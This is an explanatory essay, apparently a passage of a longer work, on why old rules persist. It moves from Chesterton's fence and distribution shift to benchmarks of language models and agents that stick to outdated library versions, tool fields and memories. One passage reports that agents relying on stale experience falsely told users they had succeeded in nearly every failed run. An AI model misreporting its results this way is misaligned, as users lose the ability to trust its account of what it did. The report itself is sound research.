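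Hoxha and colleagues think that a tendency to alternate between options helps agents anticipate reversals. This fits the finding that, with seven reversals, the tendency was strongest when reversals came at fixed intervals and weakest when they could come at any time. Some tendency to alternate still evolved when reversals were unpredictable, perhaps because it made agents check the other option.

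A bias toward learning more from better-than-expected results than from worse ones survived moderate change better. It also makes agents slow to abandon an option, but they still respond to repeated disappointments. This bias evolved in most runs with one or seven reversals, and in none with 31. Discounting bad luck can therefore be useful in a world that sometimes changes, whereas repeating a choice regardless of results was not useful in these simulations. However, the simulations included no penalty for thinking or switching, so they omit two of the main reasons for keeping an old rule.

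### Chesterton's fence

In 1929, the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer sends him away to think and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he knows what it is for.

The argument is strongest when a rule prevents harm that nobody would connect with it. A reformer who asked the Latin American cooks why they treated maize as they did would not have learned that it prevented pellagra. If he had persuaded them to stop, people would have fallen ill only later. His failure to find a use for the practice would have been poor evidence that it had none.

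But Chesterton told the reformer to find out what the fence is for, not to keep it forever. If people could never remove a rule without knowing its original purpose, the rules with the least documented support would be the hardest to remove.

An example with invented figures shows how to decide how long to wait. Suppose the fence costs travellers £2 a day in detours, and there is a 5% chance that it holds back a bull that would do £5,000 of damage. The expected damage from removing the fence at once is £250, while spending five days asking the neighbours costs £10, so the reformer should ask. If he hears nothing about a bull in a month of asking and lowers his estimate to 1%, the expected damage falls to £50. Another month of detours would cost about £60, so he should take the fence down. He could reduce the risk further by opening a gate for a day while somebody watches, but only if the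 danger would appear that quickly, as pellagra would not.

### When persistence is justified

For someone acting alone, reviewing a rule now is worthwhile when

p × L × T > F

where p is the chance that a better rule is available, L is how much the old rule then loses per year, T is how many years the improvement would last, and F is the review cost. For the shop owner before the email, the left side was £130 and the right side £400. The case for keeping the old rule is stronger if a review might miss the better one or lead her to a worse one.

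When circumstances rarely change, p stays low, but it rises with the time since anyone last checked. Very frequent change can also justify keeping an old rule, as in Barilla's model, because it makes T short. In that case, the best rule is usually one that assumes little about current conditions.

L is low when errors do little harm, but it is an average that has to include rare disasters, so the security guard should keep checking noises. F is higher when a review takes a lot of work or when other people have formed habits and made commitments that rely on the rule. Even when F is high, agents should still make checks that take little effort.

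When feedback is noisy, one bad result is weak evidence of a change, so p barely rises after a single late parcel. Noise also makes a useful trial longer and more expensive. But it can hide a real failure for years, so it is a reason to ignore single results and review the whole record at regular intervals.

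## Models trained on data from an earlier period

The shop owner can decide whether reviewing her ordering rule is worth £400. But if she leaves a decision to a trained model, the model will keep applying what it learned until somebody changes it.

Suppose she sells ice cream in summer and uses a small program to forecast each day's sales from the temperature:

forecast = w × temperature

Here w is a *parameter*, a number that the program learns from data. Training means searching the records of past summers for the w that makes this total as small as possible:

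sum over all past days of (actual sales − w × temperature)²

If the shop has usually sold about two tubs per degree, training sets w close to 2, and the forecast for a 20 °C day is about 40 tubs. After training, w stays the same. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has billions of parameters and learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, but its developers also usually stop changing its parameters before they release it.

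A model with fixed w is more rigid than a habit. The woman with the favourite café lowered her opinion of it a little after every bad lunch, but w stays the same however bad the forecasts become. The people who keep using the model decide when to replace it, so any excess stickiness comes from them.

### New inputs and new answers

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers two problems that need different checks.

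A heatwave might bring a day at 38 °C, hotter than any in the records. The program forecasts 76 tubs, but people stay indoors and the shop sells 50. People may always have stayed indoors on days that hot, but the records didn't include one. The heatwave has changed the inputs, or in symbols P(x), the probability of each temperature x. If a rival opens next door instead, the shop might sell 25 tubs on a 20 °C day, when it used to sell 40. The records include many days at 20 °C, but the right forecast for them has changed. This is a change in P(y|x), the probability of selling y tubs at a given temperature x.

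A business owner whose model forecasts sales from the temperature can spot a heatwave with a thermometer before she orders anything. If a rival opens, the temperatures still look ordinary, so she has to compare the forecasts with her sales to detect the change. She can do that every evening, but a bank whose model predicts whether people will repay a five-year loan may wait years to find out whether they did.

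Retraining the program helps little if the old records stay in. With 180 days from before the rival opened and 20 similar days from afterwards, w is about 1.93, so the forecast for a day at 20 °C is still 38 or 39 tubs. The owner could throw away the old records, but the program would then have only 20 days to learn from. She could also add a column that shows whether the rival was open, so that the program learns a separate w for each period.

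### When people respond to the model

Following a model's advice can also make the model out of date. Suppose the owner's records show that sales double on days she offers a discount, which she has done four times a year. A program trained on those records recommends a discount every Friday. Her customers soon notice and put off their Wednesday and Thursday shopping until Friday. The records were accurate, but they came from a time when customers could not predict the discounts.

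Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*. A relation estimated under one policy can fail under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, recounts the debate over whether a government could use this relation to keep unemployment low by letting the money supply grow faster and faster. It could, if people always expected last year's inflation to continue. With inflation of 2%, 3%, 4% and then 5%, they would guess one point too low every year. But people would probably notice that they kept making the same mistake, and once they expected the rise, the gain in employment would disappear. More data from the years before the policy wouldn't have warned the government,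 because nobody had yet had a reason to adapt.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. In a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company told shareholders that the business depended on accurately forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. It had set a limit of plus or minus two percentage points on its expected profit or loss per home.

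In the third quarter of 2021, the programme bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the programme had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. In November, the company announced that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow's explanation changed between October and November. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) reports that the company stopped signing new contracts in October because of a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints". In Zillow Group's November press release (2021), the chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which "far exceeds what we anticipated". A regulatory filing by Zillow Group cites both reasons, along with other operational problems.

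These causes are hard to separate because each makes the others worse. The programme's stock grew by more than 6,600 homes in three months, so the same forecast error cost more. If renovations ran late, the company also had to sell later than planned, at the prices of that later date.

Zillow paid too much during the boom, which doesn't seem to fit the explanation that its model was trained on a calm market and then used in a volatile one. A model that still expected the old prices would have offered too little. The shareholder letter mentions the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Zillow's forecasts may have adapted to that rise and then extended it too far, which would be the opposite of sticking to an old rule.

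Sellers' behaviour might have caused losses even with a sound model. If a model values homes 5% too high as often as 5% too low, its valuations are right on average. But owners who know what their homes are worth will accept only the high offers, so the buyer overpays by 5% for every home it gets. A test on past sales wouldn't reveal this, because those sales took place before anyone could accept or refuse the model's offers. Zillow's figures aren't enough to determine whether this happened there.

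### Code for an earlier version

Computer code gives clearer evidence, because researchers can look up when the right answer changed. Programmers build on *libraries*, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. New versions add functions, remove some and change the inputs that others need. Maintainers usually mark a function as *deprecated* before removing it, to warn programmers to stop using it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models used deprecated functions at rates of 25–38% across eight libraries.

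More recent models still have trouble with changes. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular libraries for the Python language. They compared functions that had stayed the same in every version with functions that had been added, removed or altered. The scores below are averages over several tasks, out of 100:

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
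|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The unchanged functions are the control in this test of stickiness. Models scored about equally well on them regardless of which version the question was about, but their scores on changed functions fell as the version became more recent. Cipollone and colleagues found that the decline wasn't explained by the latest versions coming out too close to the end of the training data.

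They blame the mixture of versions in the training data. The ice-cream program had the same problem when it learned from days before and after the rival opened, and an extra column solved it. Naming the library's version in the request didn't improve the scores, though it should serve the same purpose for a language model as the column did for the ice-cream program. Describing what the function should do, without naming it, raised the scores by 10 to 20 points.

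When the models chose a wrong function, it was more often a familiar one that exists in most versions than one missing from the version in question. Such code may run without an error message, so nothing prompts the programmer or the model to check the documentation. The models had no tools in this test and no time to reason. In a further test, reasoning raised the scores of three models, but the gap still widened at the same rate in newer versions. A coding agent that can run tests and look things up might do better, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

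A newer answer can also be wrong. Many projects deliberately stay on an old version of a library, so a model that always wrote for the latest version would give them code for the wrong version.

Language models also tend to choose library versions that were already old when their training data ended. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions and asked them to note which version of each library their code needed. The choices clustered around popular releases from 9 to 31 months before the end of each model's training data. When the models were released, that data was already about half a year out of date for GPT-5.4 and about 13 months out of date for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

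A likely reason is that a release which has been popular for years appears in far more code than one from last month. The model then favours what was common over what is current, much as a person who has placed hundreds of orders six weeks ahead may do it again by default. In 37–56% of tasks, at least one of the chosen versions had a known security flaw, and people had usually published the flaw before the model's training data ended. (The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the share in ordinary programming is probably lower.)

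The way GPT-5.4 was asked to specify libraries made a large difference. When it wrote the version next to each library in the code, it gave a number 95% of the time, and 46% of tasks included a flawed version. When it wrote a separate list of libraries, it gave a number only 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues assumed that the computer would install the latest release when no number was given, and the share of tasks with a flaw fell to 28%. Leaving out the number kept the instruction from becoming outdated, just as "order as far ahead as the supplier needs" still works when delivery times change. But the latest release may not work with the rest of the code, which is why programmers fix versions.

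### Familiar problems with one detail changed

Some researchers test models on well-known problems altered so that the usual answer is wrong. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple written puzzles in Chinese and made a slightly different version of each. In one, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

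DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% of the original puzzles but only 23% of the altered ones, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30%. To test whether the models were understandably treating the changes as typing errors and answering the question the user seemed to mean, the researchers added a note that the problems were correct and that the model should follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered puzzles rose by only about five points on average, and scores on the originals fell by about three. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

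*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to medicine, with 5,383 pairs of nearly identical patient descriptions. In each pair, the altered description has different key symptoms that point to another disease. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original patient correctly gave the same diagnosis to the altered one. The rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

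Those percentages cover only the pairs in which a model diagnosed the original patient correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Among those 54, it repeated the original diagnosis for 33 of the altered patients, gave the correct new diagnosis for 11 and suggested a third disease for the other 10.

Chen and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to the trap, and they suspect that larger models rely more heavily on familiar patterns. Their results give this suspicion only mixed support. Among the Qwen3 models, the failure rate fell from 54% for the smallest to 43% for the two larger ones, and the leading commercial models can't be compared by size because their makers don't publish it. The results therefore don't show that greater size made models more vulnerable.

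The researchers kept an altered case only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that it pointed to the new disease. Yet the same three models fell for the trap in 46–61% of the altered cases whose originals they had diagnosed correctly. This suggests that they could often recognise the right answer when somebody proposed it but didn't produce it themselves, much like the chess players who missed the shorter mate.

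These tests measure how strongly a familiar pattern influences a model's answers, but not how well the model adapts to a changed world, because the facts behind the original questions haven't changed. Cars that drive towards each other still meet, and the original patient still has the original disease. The question also contains everything the model needs, whereas a model trained before a library changed can't work out the new function by reading the request more carefully. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to the water-jar experiments by showing models one type of sum before another, but they used only six problems per condition, too few to support a conclusion.

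### Supplying current information

Retraining a large model is expensive, so people often leave the parameters unchanged and put up-to-date documents into the request. The model then has the new information, but its parameters still bias it toward the old pattern.

Ashik and colleagues tested how well models write code using library changes that came after their training data, with 270 such changes. The models' training data ended before December 2023, which makes them old by 2026 standards. When given only a short description of the change, 75% of answers made some use of it, and 43% of those ran without an error. With the full documentation, 93% made some use of it, and 66% of those ran. The share of all answers that both used the change and ran roughly doubled, from about 32% to 62%. Also asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the proportion that ran from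 66% to about 74%.

The models had most trouble with functions that kept their purpose but needed slightly different information. Even when the models had the documentation, only 58% of the code using these functions ran. Ashik and colleagues think that small changes like these conflict most directly with what the models have learned. A function with a new name may be easier because the old pattern doesn't fit it as well.

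Documents go out of date too. Programmers often give a coding agent a file of standing instructions about their project, such as "Use print() for progress messages". *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a line describes the code as it was when somebody wrote the instruction. If the code changes, the description becomes false but still reads as a command. Some software makes this worse by telling the model to follow the instructions exactly, while the model reads the current code only when it opens the relevant source file.

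An old instruction doesn't always do much harm. In the experiments in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents that followed outdated guidance returned to the current code or command in 130 of 133 cases, typically within two to four further steps. They fixed the bug in nearly every run. One outdated command was supposed to run the project's tests but ran none. Claude Sonnet averaged 7.8 steps with it and 5.8 with the correct command, though that difference could be due to chance. An agent has a fair chance of noticing that no tests have run, but it gets no such clue from an outdated instruction about progress messages, because the messages still appear.

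Where a fixed answer exists, it is safer to give it to the model than to let the model choose. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them specific versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of known flaws. The source's maintainers then have to do the reviewing and keep the source current.

### Models that keep learning

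Developers could avoid the problem by continuing to train a model on new data, but Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard neural networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks when trained on a long series of them. They call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Dohare's group largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units. Without such a remedy, a developer may do better to train a new network from scratch than to keep updating an old one.

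Shi's study follows a simulated household that keeps learning through a large change in policy. The household decides how much to consume and store, and how much money to hold. It learns by trial and error, adding some random variation to its choices. Money makes buying things cheaper but loses value when prices rise. For about 27 simulated years, the supply of money stays constant. Then, without announcement, it begins to grow by 1% a day, and the household has about 60 years to adapt.

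After those 60 years, continued learning had moved the old rule in the right direction, but only part of the way. A household that experimented a lot held 25% less money than before, and one that experimented less held 22% less. A household with *rational expectations*, which understands the economy fully, cut its holdings by about 90%.

Shi attributes the learning household's shortfall from the benchmark to the experimenting itself, since a household that always varies its choices never settles on the best one. That explanation fits poorly with the results, because the household that experimented more came closer to the benchmark. The benchmark may also be too demanding. Shi solved it separately for each policy, so the benchmark household never had to discover the change. The benchmark household also takes prices as given, whereas the learning household is the only one in its economy and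 its demand for money helps to set the price level.

The household also struggled to detect policy changes that altered its rewards only slightly. Shi therefore chose an extreme rate of money growth, 1% a day, which would multiply the money supply by about 38 in a year.

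## AI agents that reuse their own past successes

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, but the model can still use experience from earlier tasks if the program running it saves text and gives it to the model again. An *AI agent* is a model running in such a program. The program gives the model a user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the input fields it needs. When the model writes a *call* to a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model replies that the task is done.

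That growing conversation is the simplest form of experience. Many agents also write notes to a file that they see at the start of later sessions, or search old notes for the few that match a new request. Some save a script that worked, known as a *skill*, and run it again. These methods spare the agent from working out the same thing twice, and the shop owner has an ordering rule for the same reason.

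Suppose an agent has learned to schedule meetings with a calendar service that takes the participants in a field called "attendees". The service's developers then rename the field "guests". When the agent uses the old name, the service accepts the call but ignores the field and stores a meeting without participants. This is a *silent change*, one that produces no error message or other direct signal to the agent. An error would have let the agent know to look for the new name. Without one, the agent may still find the change if it looks for it.

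The calendar comes from an experiment in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), but real services can behave the same way. The paper cites a test of five live services, four of which ignored a field they didn't recognise. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) warns that saved skills can fail silently when a service changes. Agents are also bad at noticing such failures. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

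### When experience is worse than none

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (July 2026) reported that no one had yet tested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their memory contains the old way of using it. The main studies are so recent that they are all preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent first completed a task on one version, and they kept only successful attempts. The agent then received a similar task, either on the same version, where its experience was still valid, or on the other version, where its experience was outdated and it was not told of the switch. A third group had no earlier task. They ran each change in both directions, so neither version was always the new one.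 Across all their experiments, they tested six models in 12,624 episodes, of which they excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

Some changes affected the name of a field or the values it accepted. Others affected what a number meant, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. The table shows how often the final task succeeded:

| What changed, and where the agent could read about it | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
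|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, explained in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

In the last row, the correct name was in the text the model had just received, but about half of the experienced agents still failed. One agent noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field called duration_minutes and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

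Experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation, searching it before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. Agents without experience searched it first in every run when the fields were listed only in the documentation, and in 70% of runs when it explained a number whose meaning had changed. Agents with outdated experience told the user they had succeeded in 347 of their 348 failed runs when the documentation was complete, and in 92% of failed runs when it was incomplete.

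The averages combine very different results from individual models. After making a change, Qwen3.8-Flash always checked what the service had stored, and it nearly always corrected its mistakes. It succeeded in 93% of the tasks in the first row despite its outdated experience, while four other models succeeded in 2% or fewer.

Agents with more practice on the old version did worse. With complete documentation, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The water-jar experiments showed a similar trend in people. Xu and colleagues note the resemblance to the Einstellung effect but do not claim that the two have the same cause. They haven't established why earlier successes make agents stop checking.

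Some of these failures are more reasonable than others. In the first row of the table, the user had told the agent what the numbers meant during the earlier task (for example, that 4 was the highest priority), and the final task came later in the same conversation. Nothing suggested that the meaning had changed. The agents without experience did better partly because they guessed, and their guess often matched one of the two versions. The outdated agents were sticky, but it is hard to blame them for anything except not looking at the result. In the last row, the agents could have read the current definition with almost no effort, so their stickiness was clearly excessive.

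Outdated experience can also be much better than none. In another set of tasks, the final request depended on something the agent had learned earlier, such as which two people made up "my review panel". Without the earlier task, agents succeeded 3–10% of the time. With outdated experience, they succeeded 47% of the time when it was in the conversation, 72% when it was in a memory file, 76% when the program retrieved matching notes and 61% when they had saved a skill. They nearly always remembered the right people but often put them in the wrong field. Deleting old memories would have prevented that mistake but also lost the names.

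The services were small and artificial, the tasks were short, and only one detail changed at a time. None of the six models was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and all six ran in the same simple program. A commercial agent with its own checking steps might do better.

### Which reminders work

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the agents that had outdated experience. They tested some remedies only with complete documentation and others also with documentation that left out what the numbers meant. Each *model call* in the table is one run of the model, so the number of calls roughly measures cost.

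| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the general instructions | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
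| The documentation itself, in the general instructions | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Service shows what it has stored after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |

Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped, even though the notice pointed them to the documentation. The placement of instructions mattered more. When the researchers put "check the documentation" in the general instructions that open the conversation, 98% of agents obeyed during the earlier task but only 4% did during the final one. Agents also succeeded less often than they did with no instruction, probably because they had now read the old documentation and thought they knew the answer. One wrote that it "already" knew the format from its previous search.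 When the researchers put the same instruction next to the final request, every agent searched again.

But searching doesn't help if the documentation doesn't contain the answer, as the 25% shows. Reading back the result works in both cases because the stored meeting shows whether anyone is invited. Xu and colleagues found that this took more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience, which needed about three, though some of the extra calls went to repairing the mistake. They didn't measure how many calls the instruction adds when nothing has changed, which would be the case on most days.

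When the agent's past experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised the average from 2.9 to 3.6 calls per task and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%. If one task in 100 comes just after a silent change, the instruction adds about 63 calls over those 100 tasks and prevents about half a failure, which is nearly 120 extra calls for each failure prevented. That may be worthwhile if the failure would leave a board meeting with nobody invited, but not if it would only put a shopping list in the wrong order.

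The developers of a service can reduce the work of checking for every agent. When the service showed the stored meeting after every change, agents with valid experience needed no additional calls. Some agents with outdated experience still did nothing when the response showed the wrong result, which accounted for 59 of the 77 remaining failures. The service could also reject unknown fields, which would turn the silent change into an error, but the researchers didn't test this.

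Agents copy good habits as well as bad ones. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues wrote the history of the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent read back the result. Agents given this history read back their own results in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%, compared with 30% and 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. Xu and colleagues present this mainly as a warning to other researchers, who often write such histories and may therefore underestimate the problem. The finding also suggests that a saved skill should include the check along with the call.

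### When the old tool visibly fails

An agent can also be slow to change when its usual tool starts returning errors. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. The agents had to schedule meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others returned only a failure message. Nobody told the agents when the working group changed.

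Each run started with A working and then switched to B. After 40 requests, Ye copied the run and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A started working again, or C worked for the first time. The first continuation is the control, because the agent had the same history but faced no new change. Ye did this 16 times with each of four models.

The main score starts from the share of tool calls that went to the working group after each change, leaving out supporting tools that every agent needed. Ye multiplies these shares together. A task counts as completed if the agent called the working group at least once, used the necessary supporting tools and did nothing forbidden. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with the score in brackets:

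| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% (0.28) | 100% (0.27) | 87% (0.14) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% (0.82) | 75% (0.41) | 66% (0.38) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% (0.64) | 74% (0.45) | 39% (0.15) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% (0.22) | 99% (0.31) | 60% (0.06) |

GPT-5.5 has low scores but completes nearly every task because it often calls several groups for the same one. If it always calls one tool from the working group and one from another, half of its calls go to the working group, so after two changes its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though it hasn't failed once. Its low score isn't mainly a reaction to the latest change, since it scored about the same in the control, where B kept working, as when A returned. The extra calls are wasteful, but they also protect the agent against a change it can't foresee.

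DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, chose one group early in many runs and kept to it, so it did very well or very badly depending on whether that group was working. MiMo-V2.5 usually mixed A and B. In one run where C became the only working group, it searched harder among the A and B tools it already used, calling them repeatedly, but it never tried C and finally drafted an email saying that no time was available.

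Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups. The average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5, from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and only from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo-V2.5. GPT-5.5 improved much less than its sixfold rise suggests, because the score penalises mixing and the instruction forbids it. But the instruction did help GPT-5.5 find the working group. After a change to C, the share of tasks in which it left that group out fell from 18% to zero.

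The two models that responded best to the instruction also scored highest on a general capability index. Capability might explain the difference, but four models are too few to show it. On its own, a clearer error message saying that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable barely changed the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though Ye tried this in only five runs with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

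### Old names for new tools

In Ye's test, an agent whose tool fails can try another group. A harder case is a tool that still works but now does something else. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_x9", so they had to discover what each one did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks, and in the version with *drift*, seven of the names moved to different tools between one task and the next.

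The best models coped with drift but needed more actions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes both with and without drift, but its average number of actions per episode rose from 116 to 194 with drift. Qwen 3.6 27B completed 11 episodes without drift and five with it.

The researchers counted *stale calls*, in which an agent used a name that drift had made invalid for its purpose. They then gave four of the models a permanent record of what they had learned about the tools, which the models could update as they went:

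| Model | Stale calls per task, no record | Stale calls per task, with record | Episodes completed, no record | Episodes completed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |

Toh and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more stale calls because its record kept old names it had failed to correct. But it also completed more episodes. With 20 episodes per condition, a difference of one or two means little, but the record doesn't seem to have done harm overall.

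A stale call isn't always a mistake, because an agent that doesn't know whether a name has moved can find out by using it. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls, but only because it gave up early and completed nothing. What an agent does after discovering that a name has moved matters more, and the researchers found a shortcut at this stage that the agents generally missed.

Suppose the agent has learned that the name a calls "read", b calls "list" and c calls "ping". It needs "read" and calls a, but gets "ping". Since "ping" used to be at c, c may now belong to another tool that has moved, so the agent calls c next. There it finds "list", which used to be at b, so it calls b and finds "read". In the benchmark, this method needs at most six extra calls after one round of drift, compared with about 14 for trying names at random. The agents mostly searched far more widely than this, and giving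 them more time to reason led them to search more rather than use this method.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the method works reliably only for an agent that has identified every tool. By the end of the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had successfully used about 21 of the 28 tools and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22. An agent with gaps in its record could reach a tool it had never seen and be unable to continue. Real updates also rarely shuffle tool names in a circle.

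### Memories that a later remark makes false

An agent's memories of its user can also go out of date, and a tool's definition won't show the change. Suppose a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day. Months later, he mentions that he has broken his leg but doesn't say that he has stopped cycling, so the assistant has to infer it.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios of this sort for *STALE* and buried the two remarks in long records of unrelated conversation. They asked three kinds of question about each scenario. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact is still true, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for something that depends on the new fact without mentioning it, such as a travel plan for the week.

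Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, with 55.2% of answers correct overall. GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. The researchers also built a prototype called CUPMem, which reviews old memories whenever new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. In the table, a *direct* change means both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. An *indirect* change means one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does.

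| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | CUPMem, direct | CUPMem, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

When asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually tell that a fact was out of date, but it often went along with users who assumed it was still true. Similarly, the shop owner answers "one week" but still orders six weeks ahead. CUPMem raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of that gain came from rejecting false assumptions and recognising outdated facts. On practical requests, GPT-4o mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

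Another memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for over two-thirds of the questions, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle. But when new information arrived, LightMem flagged only 3.3% of the related old memories it had found for updating. It kept both the old and new versions, and the model often answered from the old one.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions that dry heat has driven a scorpion into his boot. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that he no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday. An assistant that rewrote its memory after every such hint would also make mistakes. Even the cyclist will probably ride again when his leg heals, so the assistant shouldn't delete the memory.

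*PACMI* (2026) proposes keeping old memories as history and recording which memories depend on which, so that a change in one prompts a review of those that depend on it. Someone or something must first record the right dependencies, as with Jon Doyle's 1979 program.

### Choosing which old notes to check

Even a complete record of reasons helps only if the agent reads it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short notes from an earlier stage of a business project, each linked to the record behind it. One note recorded a ban on a targeted discount that had lost customers. In half of the cases, a newer record had withdrawn the ban. A competitor's price cut made the discount tempting, and the agents could open only two of the six records before deciding how to respond.

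In the main experiment, six recent Claude and GPT models opened the record behind the ban in only 20% of episodes, compared with 33% if they had picked two notes at random. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the note and left the rest, the models opened the record in 67% of episodes.

When the ban was out of date, the agents still followed it in 77% of episodes, almost always because they had not opened the record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show them the right record, they followed the current information in 145 of 150 episodes. Ten more models from other developers showed the same pattern.

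A larger checking budget made a large difference:

| Records the agent could open | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the record behind the ban | 5.3% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 88.7% |
| Expected from random choice | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

So the agents did check the ban when they had checks left, but they gave it low priority. When they had only two checks, putting other things first could be sensible if bans rarely go out of date. The experiment didn't measure how often they do.

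The order changed when Nakayashiki gave agents one sentence advising them to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the options. The advice didn't say which note was outdated. With two checks, the share of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 in 150 to all 150, and the advice did no clear harm when the ban was still in force. Showing the date of the latest record beside every note produced no clear improvement. A new date shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters to the decision.

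The conditions favoured the advice. Only three of the six notes stated a limit, and the outdated one happened to forbid the most tempting option. When allowed only one check, agents following the advice opened the right record in 44% of episodes, only somewhat above the 33% expected from choosing among those three notes at random. An agent with hundreds of inherited rules would need some other way to decide which to check first.
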